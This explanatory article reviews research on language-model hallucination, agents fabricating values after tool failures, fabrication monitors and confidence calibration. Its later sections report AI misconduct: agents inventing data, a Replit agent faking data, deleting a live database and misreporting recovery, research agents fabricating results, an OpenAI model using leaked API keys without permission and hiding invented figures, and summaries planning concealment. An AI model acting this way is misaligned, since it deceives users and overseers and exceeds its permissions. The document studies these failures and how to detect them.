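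The "no penalty" column is less impressive than it looks because it tests something else. Abstaining made no sense there, so the researchers replaced the technique with a prompt to pick the better of the two answers. When they subtracted a point per error without telling the models, scoring still favoured the technique, which raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. Stating the penalty mainly helped the models without the technique, with Grok 4's score rising from 0.02 to 0.22. Nobody trained a model under open rubrics, so the experiment shows which technique such a test would reward, but not how much less a model trained for it would hallucinate.

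### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Language models can avoid hallucinating by abstaining, as OpenAI points out. Many people have concluded from Kalai and Vempala's "Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate" that all models must hallucinate, but Kalai and Vempala reject this reading. Their counterexample is a program that never hallucinates because it answers only what it can with a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and outputs "I don't know" to everything else. By their theorem, a model that makes no errors must be badly calibrated as a predictor of text, but that doesn't matter to somebody who wants correct answers.

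The counterexample shows that a system without hallucinations can exist, but that system answers only a fixed set of questions. Whether a general-purpose model can decline at the right moments and remain useful is a harder question. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work on this trade-off by Kalavasis and colleagues and by Kleinberg and Mullainathan. This work shows that, for broad classes of languages, any model that generalises beyond its training data will either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

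*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025), a direct rebuttal of the preprint, attributes hallucination to the transformer architecture. It argues that incentives change only how hallucination appears on the surface, and that eliminating it requires a component outside the transformer. Its evidence is an earlier experiment by the same authors with such a component, a "Licensing Oracle".

The architecture cannot be the whole cause, because the minimum error rate on facts such as birthdays applies to any calibrated learner. But the two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Kalai and colleagues agree that a model trained only to predict text will hallucinate, and their counterexample to the claim that hallucination is inevitable is a database with a rule for declining to answer, not a transformer. The two sides disagree about whether post-training can teach a transformer to decline reliably.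 Neither the theorem nor the SimpleQA experiment settles this question.

### How much of the problem grading explains

Grading can't explain why base models hallucinate, since pretraining doesn't involve graded tests. It may explain why hallucinations persist after pretraining, but there are competing explanations for that.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that limits on what models can compute and flaws in the data guarantee some hallucination, and that grading increases it. It also identifies reinforcement learning from human feedback as a cause. In this method, people compare a model's responses, and training steers the model towards the kind they prefer. Raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so models could learn to bluff even if every benchmark penalised errors.

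The SimpleQA experiment is evidence that incentives are not enough to stop models from guessing. When the researchers stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models without the technique scored below zero, so they would have done better by always abstaining. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that less than 75% of a model's answers were right, although it had been instructed to answer only above that level. The models may have kept a habit of guessing from training, as Kalai and colleagues' theory suggests. They may also have been unable to tell which of their answers were likely to be right, which clearer instructions would not fix.

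Access to a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess. When a search finds nothing, guessing still scores at least as well as declining to answer under right-or-wrong grading. Search also does little to prevent errors such as miscounting letters.

Evaluators have started to change what they reward. The preprint quotes the 2025 edition of Stanford's AI Index, which said that hallucination benchmarks "have struggled to gain traction". Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives two hallucination benchmarks their own entries. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 used a net score that subtracts a point for each error. In September 2026, the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis included AA-Omniscience, a test that penalises wrong answers, in its main ranking.

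### Rates for current models

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of both factual recall and the ability to abstain when a model doesn't know the answer. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software and other fields. The test produces three figures. Accuracy is the percentage of all questions that a model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is the percentage of wrong answers among the responses that were not correct, which also include partial answers and refusals. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is equivalent to giving one point for each right answer and deducting one for each wrong answer.

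The best net score in the November 2025 launch paper was 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. By early September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with 44, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. Much of the gain came from more correct answers. The highest accuracy rose from 57% in April, as Artificial Analysis reported at the time, to 67% in September.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy, so its scores are not comparable with earlier ones. Gemini 4 Carbon leads on net score with 54, and Claude Fable 5.1 leads on accuracy. The published figures are enough to work out roughly how each model's responses divide up:

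| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |

Fable's hallucination rate of 69% means that it gives a wrong answer to about two-thirds of the questions it fails to get right, or about one question in five overall. Carbon does not fully answer most such questions. A difference this large between two leading models suggests that developers have considerable control over how often a model guesses.

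The lowest hallucination rate in v1.1 is 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon. Its net score is not among the top three, so it answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly. In September the lowest rate was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model can reach a rate this low by declining nearly every question. OpenAI notes that it can be easier for a small model to know its limits. For example, a model that has learned no Māori can decline a question in Māori.

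Which of the two models in the table scores higher depends on the penalty for errors. With no penalty, Fable leads by about 9 points. The two are level at a penalty of about 0.54, which makes answering worthwhile when a model is at least 35% sure. At a penalty of 3, Fable's score falls to about 2 and Carbon's to about 45, assuming that neither model changes which questions it answers. The questions are hard and meant to find gaps in a model's knowledge, so these percentages don't estimate how often an ordinary user will receive a false answer.

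## What agents report when their tools fail

AA-Omniscience tests what a model can recall. An agent with access to a bank's records doesn't have to recall an account balance, because it can look it up with a tool. If the tool doesn't return the balance, the agent should report that it is missing. Two studies from 2026 measured how often agents gave the user an answer anyway.

A tool failure is *signalled* when the tool returns an error, such as a timeout. It is *unsignalled* when the reply is marked as a success but lacks what the agent needs. *Fabrication* here means presenting as fact a value that the agent's sources did not supply, although both studies use the word more broadly.

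### A missing bank balance

For *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,024 questions about 16 kinds of company system, including banking, stock control and medical results. Each question asked for one exact value, such as the balance of account ACCT-88213-K, and each system had one tool for looking up these values. The accounts, products and patients were fictional, so the model could not have learned the answers in training.

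The test software forced the model to call the tool on its first turn, allowed more calls on the next two turns and then blocked them. Every call returned the same unusable reply, so retrying could not help. The only correct response was to report that the tool had not supplied the value.

A tool's reply might have the status "ok" but contain "#Zx!!" where the balance should be. A second model, acting as judge, sorted agents' responses to such replies into four groups.

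- An honest report withholds the balance and gives the real reason, which is that the account service returned an unreadable value.
- An unfaithful refusal also withholds the balance but gives a false reason, such as having no access to account balances, when the tool exists to provide them.
- A hedged response passes on "#Zx!!" with a warning that it may be corrupted.
- A fabrication gives a value without any warning. The value may be an invention, such as $4,182.30, or a copy of the unusable text, as in "The current balance is #Zx!!."

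Sethi and colleagues define the dishonest rate as the share of all responses that are fabrications or unfaithful refusals. "Dishonest" here refers to the content of the response and does not imply an intention to deceive. The published rates combine the two types of fabrication, which differ in how much harm they can do. A customer can see that "#Zx!!" is not a balance but cannot tell that $4,182.30 is invented.

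The main results cover only 688 of the 1,024 questions. The other 336 asked for something the tool was never meant to provide, so a refusal that gave this reason was accurate. The judge often labelled such refusals unfaithful anyway, and when a person checked ten of these labels, all ten were wrong.

### What a difference an error message makes

The main model was Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its instructions included a sentence telling it to base its answer on the value the tool returned, as a company's instructions might. Under this prompt 97 of the 688 responses, or 14.1%, were dishonest, and all but one of those were fabrications. The rate depended heavily on the type of failure, with 86 responses for each type:

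| What the tool returned | Status | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|---|
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | ok | 45.3% |
| Corrupted text in place of the value | ok | 23.3% |
| Outdated information or an unavailable value | ok | 18.6% |
| Data without the necessary field | ok | 14.0% |
| An empty result | ok | 8.1% |
| A reply that breaks off before the value | ok | 3.5% |
| A server error | error | 0% |
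| A timeout | error | 0% |

None of the 172 responses to signalled failures was dishonest, though the true rate could be as high as about 1.7%. Across the six unsignalled types, 18.8% of responses were dishonest. The overall rate of 14.1% therefore depends on the researchers' decision to signal a quarter of the failures, and a company with a larger share of silent failures could expect a higher rate.

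The two worst types of unsignalled failure replace the value with text. A model told to answer with the returned value may copy that text, so some of the 45.3% may be responses such as "The balance is [REDACTED]", which would mislead few customers.

Outdated information is more likely to mislead people because it looks normal. In January 2026, OpenAI wrote on its alignment blog about an example from real use. Someone who had just felt a strong earthquake asked where its epicentre was, and the assistant gave a confident but inaccurate answer based on outdated sources.

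The sentence about relying on the tool was not the main cause of the dishonest responses. Without it, 10.2% of responses were still dishonest. With a more insistent version, 12.1% were, slightly fewer than with the original. Three other models fabricated more often with the sentence than without it, by 6 to 17 percentage points.

Many developers build agents with a framework, a software package that includes instructions for the model. Sethi and colleagues read the instructions in nine frameworks and found that none specified what to do when a tool fails. In the three they tested, the dishonest rate was 12.1% with smolagents, 13.4% with LlamaIndex and 24.7% with CrewAI, whose prompt most firmly requires a final answer. The LlamaIndex and CrewAI figures come from a simpler test in which the model responded only once, so the comparison with smolagents is rough. Still, firmly requiring an answer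 probably encourages the model to guess, much as a test does when it gives no credit for "I don't know".

### A status line before the answer

The best remedy in the study was an instruction to begin each response with a line reading either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED". The model had to choose FAILED whenever the tool had not returned a usable value. This cut dishonest responses from 97 to six, or 0.87% of all responses. Compared with the original prompt, 92 responses improved and one got worse.

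Sethi and colleagues also told the model to check the tool's reply but gave it no status to report. Dishonest responses fell to 4.5% when this instruction replaced the sentence about relying on the tool, and to 6.5% when it was added after that sentence. The researchers conclude that the model mainly needed an approved alternative to answering.

The order of the text probably helps too, because a model is unlikely to follow a line that ends in "FAILED" with an invented balance. But the instruction also listed examples of unusable replies, including redacted placeholders, unreadable text and empty results, that closely match the failures in the test. Some of the improvement may come from those examples. If so, the instruction would work less well against failures it doesn't list.

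The status line had a smaller effect with the frameworks. It reduced the dishonest rate from 13.4% to 3.6% with LlamaIndex and from 12.1% to 5.8% with smolagents. With CrewAI, it reduced the rate from 28.3% to 6.1% on the half of the systems held back for the final test.

A simple program can read the line and stop a response before it reaches the user. At least 99.7% of the responses marked FAILED were honest reports. When a model left the line out, nearly half of its responses were fabrications, so the program should also stop any response without the line.

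However, every tool call in the experiment failed, so a model that always wrote FAILED would have got a perfect score. Before adopting the status line, a developer would need to test how often it leads the model to reject good data.

Sethi and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, having an ordinary program inspect each tool reply before the model receives it and convert unsignalled failures into error messages. The program could easily detect that "#Zx!!" is not a number, but it would have more trouble detecting a balance that was correct last month and has since changed.

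### Wrong totals from partial data

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave agents longer tasks on a small computer system with real files, databases and a local web server. Each of the 30 tasks needed a minimum of two to seven tool calls, depending on the task, and had another route to the right answer if the obvious one failed. The researchers tested four models with nine types of fault, in 525 faulty runs per model.

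A judge model compared every final answer with the known right answer. It graded the run as correct, as an honest failure if the agent reported no result, or as fabricated if the agent asserted a wrong or unsupported value. Overall, 45.6% of the runs were correct, 37.1% were honest failures and 17.3% were fabricated. Here are the results by type of fault:

| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
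|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed data | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Network error | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Program exits with an error | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| File or page not found | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
| Database locked | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

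In one run, the agent needed the total revenue from a table, but the tool returned only half the rows. The agent added those up and reported $32,000 as the total "across all rows", when the correct total was $48,750.

The fabrication rate of 38.3% probably understates the effect of partial data. In 17 of the 324 runs of this type, the agent never made the call that would have triggered the fault. In another 84, the fault changed nothing, for example because the result had only one row. If all the fabrications occurred in the remaining 223 runs, the rate there was about 56%.

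A cut-off reply had the lowest rate of any unsignalled failure in the bank-balance study, while partial data had the highest rate here. The rates differ because Sethi and colleagues removed the one value the question asked for, so the model could see that it was missing, while Kaynar and colleagues left a shorter table that still looked complete. A status line would probably not have helped with that table, because an agent that sees nothing wrong with its data would write "OK".

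The $32,000 is also a different kind of error from an invented balance. The agent had evidence for every row it added and did the arithmetic correctly, but it wrongly assumed that it had all the rows, which it could have checked by asking the database for a count. By the narrower definition of fabrication, this answer is false but not fabricated, like an outdated closing time copied from a museum's own website. The study's 17.3% rate includes both sincere errors like this and pure inventions, so it does not measure how often agents make things up.

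Fabrication rates also varied by model. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 5.5% of its runs, Llama-3.1-70B in 18.7%, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 19.0% and Llama-3.1-8B in 25.9%. Haiku gave the right answer almost as often as DeepSeek, in 63% of runs against 68%, but fabricated more than three times as often. Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault matters more than the model, but the difference in their figures is small. The type of fault explains 6.1% of the variance in fabrication and the model explains 3.8%.

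### Silent ingestion

Kaynar and colleagues argue that agents usually fabricate before they have tried everything else, through what they call *silent ingestion*. The agent accepts faulty data the first time it sees them, without retrying or mentioning a problem, and bases its answer on them.

In runs where the fault was permanent, agents that repeated a visibly failed call at most once fabricated in 20.7% of runs, and those that repeated it three or more times fabricated in 7.0%. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the runs with the most fabrication were those where a call returned partial data. Such a call doesn't visibly fail, so nearly all of these runs are in the first group by definition. After denied access, where agents could see the failure, the fabrication rate was between 11% and 15% however often they retried.

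A better test kept the task and the faulty call the same and changed only the tool's reply, so any difference in fabrication must have come from the reply. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data, 19.8% when it returned a valid but empty result and 16.0% when it returned a message that the data were unavailable. The effect varied a great deal between models. DeepSeek fabricated in 25% of runs with partial data and in none with the "unavailable" message, while the rates for Llama-3.1-8B were 37% and 33%.

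Kaynar and colleagues also ran the agents without the written reasoning that normally comes before each action. The share of correct answers hardly changed, but fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, and from 38% to 52% with partial data. Writing out the reasoning seems to help an agent detect incomplete results, but the 38% fabrication rate with reasoning is still too high to make partial data safe.

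### Why agents fabricated after denied access

Sethi and colleagues found no dishonest responses after server errors and timeouts, but Kaynar and colleagues found fabrication in 15.3% of runs in which the system denied access to a file. In both studies, the agents received a clear error message.

One difference is that the longer tasks offered other ways to look for an answer. In the bank-balance test, the model had only one tool and no other source of data when it failed. An agent that can't open a sales file may use an older copy or a related database and get a wrong total, which counts as a fabrication. Only 6.6% of these runs ended with the right answer after a denial.

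Longer tasks also give an agent more chances to make mistakes unrelated to the fault, such as misreading the question or adding up the wrong column. Kaynar and colleagues also ran every task without a fault, but they report only the faulty runs. The error rate in the fault-free runs would show how common such mistakes are.

Neither difference can be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek did the same tasks and never fabricated when the tool reported that the data were unavailable. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, fabricated in a third of those runs, and the other two models averaged about 15%. Much of the fabrication in those runs apparently came from weaker models.

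Another experiment suggests that many of these answers were avoidable. Kaynar and colleagues added an instruction to report unavailable data and never make up a value that no tool had supplied. Fabrication fell from 15% to 6% after denied permission and from 13% to 7% when the agent lacked a login. The instruction would not correct arithmetic errors, so much of the original fabrication was probably guessing. It may also have made agents give up sooner on approaches that might not have worked. The instruction did not help when data was partial (the rate went from 38% to 40%), because an agent that hasn't noticed a gap has no reason to apply the rule.

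Nobody has yet varied the number of routes or the length of the task while keeping the model and the error message the same. Giving Gemini 2.5 Flash a second, irrelevant tool in the bank-balance test would be an easy start.

An agent can also respond to a denial by removing the restriction. Kaynar and colleagues normally blocked agents from changing a file's permissions. When they allowed it, DeepSeek's share of correct answers after denied permission rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. Changing the permissions counts as a recovery in the experiment, but on a company's server it might override a restriction that somebody set on purpose.

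### Checking answers against the tools' output

An ordinary program can detect many fabrications because the agent's answer contains a number that no tool returned. Kaynar and colleagues built a monitor that makes four checks before it lets a final answer through.

1. It extracts the main values from the answer and rejects the answer if none of them appears in any tool's output.
2. If the answer contains no value to check, it asks the agent to restate the result.
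3. If the task calls for a sum, a count or an average, it recalculates the figure from the rows the agent retrieved and rejects the answer if the two differ. The program does this before the first check can reject anything, because a correct total may not appear in any tool's output.
4. A language model checks whether the answer addresses the question that the user asked.

An agent gets one chance to revise a rejected answer. After an error, the monitor also uses Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the agents, to review their work and send them advice.

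With the monitor, fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs and correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. Without the fourth check, fabrication was 13.4% and correct answers were 54.7%. Some of the improvement in correct answers probably comes from the stronger model's advice rather than the checks in code. Claude Haiku fabricated less with the monitor but also gave fewer correct answers.

An earlier version of the check asked a language model whether each answer was a fabrication. Of the 118 answers it rejected, 46 were wrong and 39 were correct. The model had to judge answers without knowing the correct ones, which is much harder than searching the tools' output for a number, and it did little better than chance.

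The monitor helped least with partial data, reducing fabrication only from 38.3% to 32.1%. It never acted in 224 of the 324 runs, because it is triggered by error messages and partial data don't produce them. The answer of $32,000 would also pass the recalculation, since it is the correct sum of the rows the agent received. To catch that mistake, the program needs outside information, such as the number of rows in the full table.

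### Gaps that agents fill themselves

Agents also supply missing information when no tool has failed. Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, read 900 records of three models working with files, spreadsheets and databases. Recurring mistakes included guessing a database's schema (the names and layout of its tables) instead of looking it up, and replacing something missing with a plausible alternative.

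A wrong guess about a column name usually produces an error, so the agent can correct the guess. A substitution is harder to notice. If an agent can't find a customer called Northgate Ltd and looks up Northgate Group instead, every later step can succeed, and the report will contain accurate figures about the wrong company. The figures all come from a tool, so the monitor's first check would accept them.

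### Defaults and mock data in generated code

Coding agents can also write programs that hide failures. Suppose a program converts sales in dollars into euros and gets the exchange rate from an online service. If the service is down, the program should stop and report an error. A coding agent might instead write it to use a rate of 1 whenever the request fails. The program then finishes normally and converts $48,750 into €48,750.

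With a hidden default of this kind, the next agent to use the program receives a plausible number marked as a success instead of an error. Neither the status line nor a search of the tools' output would reveal the failure. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) warns that bugs in generated code can similarly affect research by producing wrong results without an obvious failure.

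Using a default is often good practice, as when a program can't load a user's preferred colour scheme and uses the standard one. But if a program uses a default exchange rate, people will treat the figure calculated from it as a fact, so the program should at least record that it used a substitute.

Agents may write code that uses default values to keep a program running partly because developers often judge a program by whether it runs and passes its tests. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of AI-written papers, reports that Zhong and colleagues found that agents exploit test cases when their tasks are impossible. Using a default value is a milder way to pass without doing the work.

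Programmers also use mock data, made-up records that let them test a program before the real data are available. People can mistake these records for real ones. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, wrote on social media that the coding agent from the start-up Replit had covered up bugs with fake data and false reports, and had then deleted his live database although he had told it to make no more changes. He said the agent also told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried and succeeded. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced a separation between development and live databases.

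That separation limits what an agent can destroy, but it doesn't make the agent's reports more reliable. The agent's claim about restoring the data was an ungrounded statement about its own tools, and Lemkin found that out only because he tested it.

### Research agents

AI research agents write code, run experiments and draft papers about the results. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested two of them, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University, one of the study's researchers, later told a conference on research integrity that the agents had fabricated results when experiments did not go as expected. The agents had also run an experiment several times and reported only the best outcome, according to NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*.

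In one run, Agent Laboratory used only part of the dataset it had been given, and in another it created a synthetic dataset. The AI Scientist v2 behaved similarly. The final papers sometimes did not disclose that their results came from synthetic or reduced data.

These results differ from an invented bank balance because the agent did run an experiment. A synthetic dataset can produce a real accuracy score, which a check like Kaynar and colleagues' would find in the program's output, but the paper misstates what the score measures. A reader can't detect this from the paper alone, and the researchers needed the code and the logs of the whole process to find it, as *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* notes.

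Samuel Schmidgall, who helped develop Agent Laboratory, told reporters that the findings were "worth taking seriously" and that such systems already carry warnings about human oversight. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, said that nobody was advising researchers to publish the output as it stood. Both replies leave a human responsible for checking the output, though that person may have used the agent to save time.

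Estimates of how common these failures are depend on what counts as one. *Beyond fabrication* cites MLR-Bench, a test in which coding agents produced "fabricated or invalidated" experimental results in about 80% of inspected cases. Results can be invalid without being fabricated, so the share that agents made up may be lower. *Beyond fabrication* also cites *Into the Unknown*, which found 114 breaches of research integrity. Most involved claims about work the agent had never done or numbers that contradicted its own records. If those records are kept, software could catch many of the contradictions by comparing them with the agent's paper.

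### A model that made up earnings figures

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour by the company's models. In one, an internal model was asked to find earnings figures. It searched public code repositories for API keys, which work like passwords for software, and used them without permission. One key worked but gave access only to descriptions of the data, according to the Romanian news agency Mediafax in *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*. The model then fabricated the figures and "presented them as data from the requested source", according to the report as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*.

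The model kept looking for other ways to get the figures, so it evidently had enough information to recognise that they were missing. Silent ingestion therefore can't explain this case. DCNews, a Romanian news site citing the agency DPA, adds that the model at first tried to hide what it had done. The incident happened on 15 May 2026, and OpenAI discovered it ten days later. A program that searched the tools' output for the earnings figures might have detected the problem the same day.

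Another of the six reports concerned GPT-5.6 Sol. On long tasks, the model writes summaries of its progress to continue from. OpenAI found instructions to conceal mistakes or misbehaviour in some of these summaries. One agent that couldn't find some historical data proposed in its summary to invent plausible values and to tell the user about this only if asked. This is much stronger evidence of deception than a made-up balance, because the agent wrote down its plan to mislead.

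Mediafax reports that OpenAI detected instructions of this kind in 2.15% of the summaries it monitored while training GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, was 0.27%. Both rates cover all kinds of concealment and come from training, so they are not estimates of how often a user will receive made-up data. OpenAI also cautions that the six reports describe individual cases and do not show how often its models misbehave.

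## Whether stated confidence matches success

The status line in the bank-balance study has only two values, OK and FAILED. A percentage could give the user more information. Someone who receives a sales total marked "60% confident" knows to check it before showing it to the board, and might use one marked 98% without checking. This works only if the percentages are related to how often the agent is right.

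A confidence score is *calibrated* if about 60% of the answers marked 60% are right, about 90% of those marked 90%, and so on. It has good *discrimination* if right answers tend to get higher scores than wrong ones. A score can have either property without the other. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. A forecaster who gives 99% before every wet day and 95% before every dry one separates the days perfectly, but his numbers are badly calibrated, so anyone who takes them literally will expect rain every day.

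### Scoring ten predictions

Suppose an agent answers ten questions. It states 90% confidence in five of its answers and gets four right, and it states 70% confidence in the other five and gets two right.

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by confidence, usually ten bins of equal width, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

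where n_b is the number of answers in bin *b* and N is the total. Here it is 0.5 × |0.8 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.4 − 0.7| = 0.20.

The *Brier score* doesn't need bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence qᵢ and the outcome oᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (qᵢ − oᵢ)².

The four right answers at 90% confidence contribute 0.01 each, and the wrong one contributes 0.81. At 70%, the two right answers contribute 0.09 each, and the three wrong ones contribute 0.49 each. The total for the ten answers is 2.50, so the score, which is the average, is 0.25. Lower is better for both measures.

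The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 of them and ties in 10, so the AUROC is 17/24, or 0.71, compared with 0.5 for chance.

| Confidence stated for the same ten answers | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
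|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 70%, as above | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| Always 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 99% if right, 95% if wrong | 0.37 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| 80% and 40% instead of 90% and 70% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

Always stating 60%, the overall success rate, scores better than the agent on two of the three measures, even though it gives every answer the same confidence. The last row shows the effect of *recalibration*, which replaces each stated confidence with the success rate observed at that confidence. This removes the calibration error but leaves the ranking unchanged. It would work less well on new questions, because five answers are too few to estimate a success rate reliably. Even if the true rate were exactly 80%, the rate observed in five answers would differ from it by 13 percentage points on average.

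The Brier score rewards honest probabilities. If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the agent states *q*, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The agent's stated confidence, q, affects only the first term, which is smallest when q = p. Without the squaring, the score would be the distance between confidence and outcome. Its expected value would be p + q(1 − 2p), and an agent that was 60% sure would do best by stating 100%. Statisticians call a score a *proper scoring rule* if honest reporting gives the best expected score.

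### Where the number comes from

Developers get a confidence score from a language model in three main ways: they read its token probabilities, ask it for a percentage, or ask the question repeatedly and count how many answers agree.

Token probabilities suit multiple-choice questions, where a program can compare the probabilities of A, B, C and D. Longer answers are harder because a model can word the same answer in many ways, which splits its probability among them. When a model reasons first, the token probabilities of its answer mostly reflect how faithfully it copies its own conclusion. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) averaged the token probabilities of such answers. The averages ranked correct answers above wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.72, but their calibration error was 0.36. In a variant called P(True), a program shows the model an answer,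 asks whether it is right, and reads the probability of the token "true".

Any model can state a percentage, even when its provider hides token probabilities. But the model generates "90%" like any other text, and may only be imitating how people express certainty. Studies disagree on whether stated percentages work better than token probabilities. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Tian and colleagues that found stated percentages better calibrated for models trained on human feedback. Its own test favoured P(True), a measure based on token probabilities, for nearly all the chat models. The test asked about all four options of each question in turn, so three-quarters of the proposed answers were wrong, which heavily penalises a model that accepts any answer it is shown.

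A program can estimate a model's confidence from how often its sampled responses agree, without access to the model's internals. If seven of ten responses give the same answer, the score is 0.7. The program must recognise different wordings of the same answer, which a method called semantic entropy is designed to do. Generating ten responses takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, and a model that makes the same mistake every time still gets a score of 1.0.

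### One response or the whole question

A model that samples its answers may get a question right on some attempts and wrong on others, so the probability that a particular answer is right can differ from the probability that the model gets the question right. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *On Calibration of Large Language Models* that research has mostly addressed only the first probability. They define a model's *expected accuracy* on a question, μ, as the share of its responses that would be right if it answered the question infinitely many times, and they estimated it from 100 responses.

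Suppose μ, the probability that a sampled response is correct, is 0.7 for some question. Each response is either right or wrong, so perfect confidence in a response would be 1 or 0, while perfect confidence in the model's ability on the question would be 0.7. Yang and colleagues prove that the average Brier score against single responses equals the Brier score against μ plus the average of μ(1 − μ). A model that states 0.7 here therefore scores 0 against μ but an average of 0.21 against single responses. Part of a poor score against single responses can thus come from the decoder's randomness rather than from misjudged confidence.

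The difference matters when an agent can try again. The chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − μ)ᵏ, so a model with a success rate of μ = 0.3 has a 76% chance of solving the question within four attempts. Someone who saw only one wrong response and took the success rate to be zero would predict 0%. On 500 mathematics problems, predictions made this way for 64 attempts by Qwen3-8B had a mean squared error of 0.154. The error was 0.013 for predictions from a *probe*, a simple linear model applied to the network's internal activations before the network writes anything.

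Stated percentages can serve the same purpose, but their quality varies by model. When Yang and colleagues asked models to state their confidence before answering, gpt-oss-20b's percentages had better Brier scores than its P(True) on all seven datasets. For Olmo-3-7B, P(True) had better scores on four of the seven.

A support bot deciding whether to send an email it has drafted needs an estimate of how likely that draft is to be right. Software choosing which of several models should answer a customer's question needs an estimate of each model's accuracy on that question, preferably before any of them replies.

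### What training does to calibration

Post-training usually makes models more accurate but less well calibrated. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the base and post-trained versions of six open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, using the token probabilities of the four options. Average calibration error was 0.06 for the base models and 0.22 for the post-trained models in their normal chat format, while accuracy rose by about five percentage points. The error rose from 0.06 to 0.11 for Llama 3.1 70B, but from 0.06 to 0.42 for Gemma 3 4B.

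The training itself caused most of the error, since removing the chat format lowered the average only to 0.19. But the format also affects confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models the same answer either as part of their own reply or as part of the user's message, and asked how likely it was to be right. Confidence was higher when the answer appeared in the model's own reply, by 16 points on average with P(True), 18 with stated percentages, and 27 when models chose from phrases such as "somewhat high". Presenting a model's answer as the user's is therefore an easy way to reduce overconfidence. It may introduce a different bias, though, because training on human feedback can also make models adjust their confidence to agree with the user, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes.

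One likely cause of the overconfidence is that reward models, like human raters, tend to prefer confident responses. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers usually gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which encourages guessing, as right-or-wrong tests do. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B this way and tested it on problems from a mathematics competition. The model's calibration error rose from 0.312 to 0.362 as its accuracy improved.

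Damani and colleagues changed the reward. Their model states an answer and a confidence *q*, and receives

1 − (q − 1)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one.

A wrong answer loses 0.81 if the model states 90% confidence and 0.01 if it states 10%. For a given answer, the best *q* is the honest probability *p*, as with any Brier score. Substituting q = p gives an expected reward of p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with *p*, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Without the correctness reward, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0%. The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, fails even with the correctness reward added, because an honest answer with a 20% chance of being right would earn about −0.30 on average, while a deliberately wrong one stated at 0% would earn 0.

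Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of those paragraphs so that the model would often lack evidence.

| Training reward | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, new datasets | ECE, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

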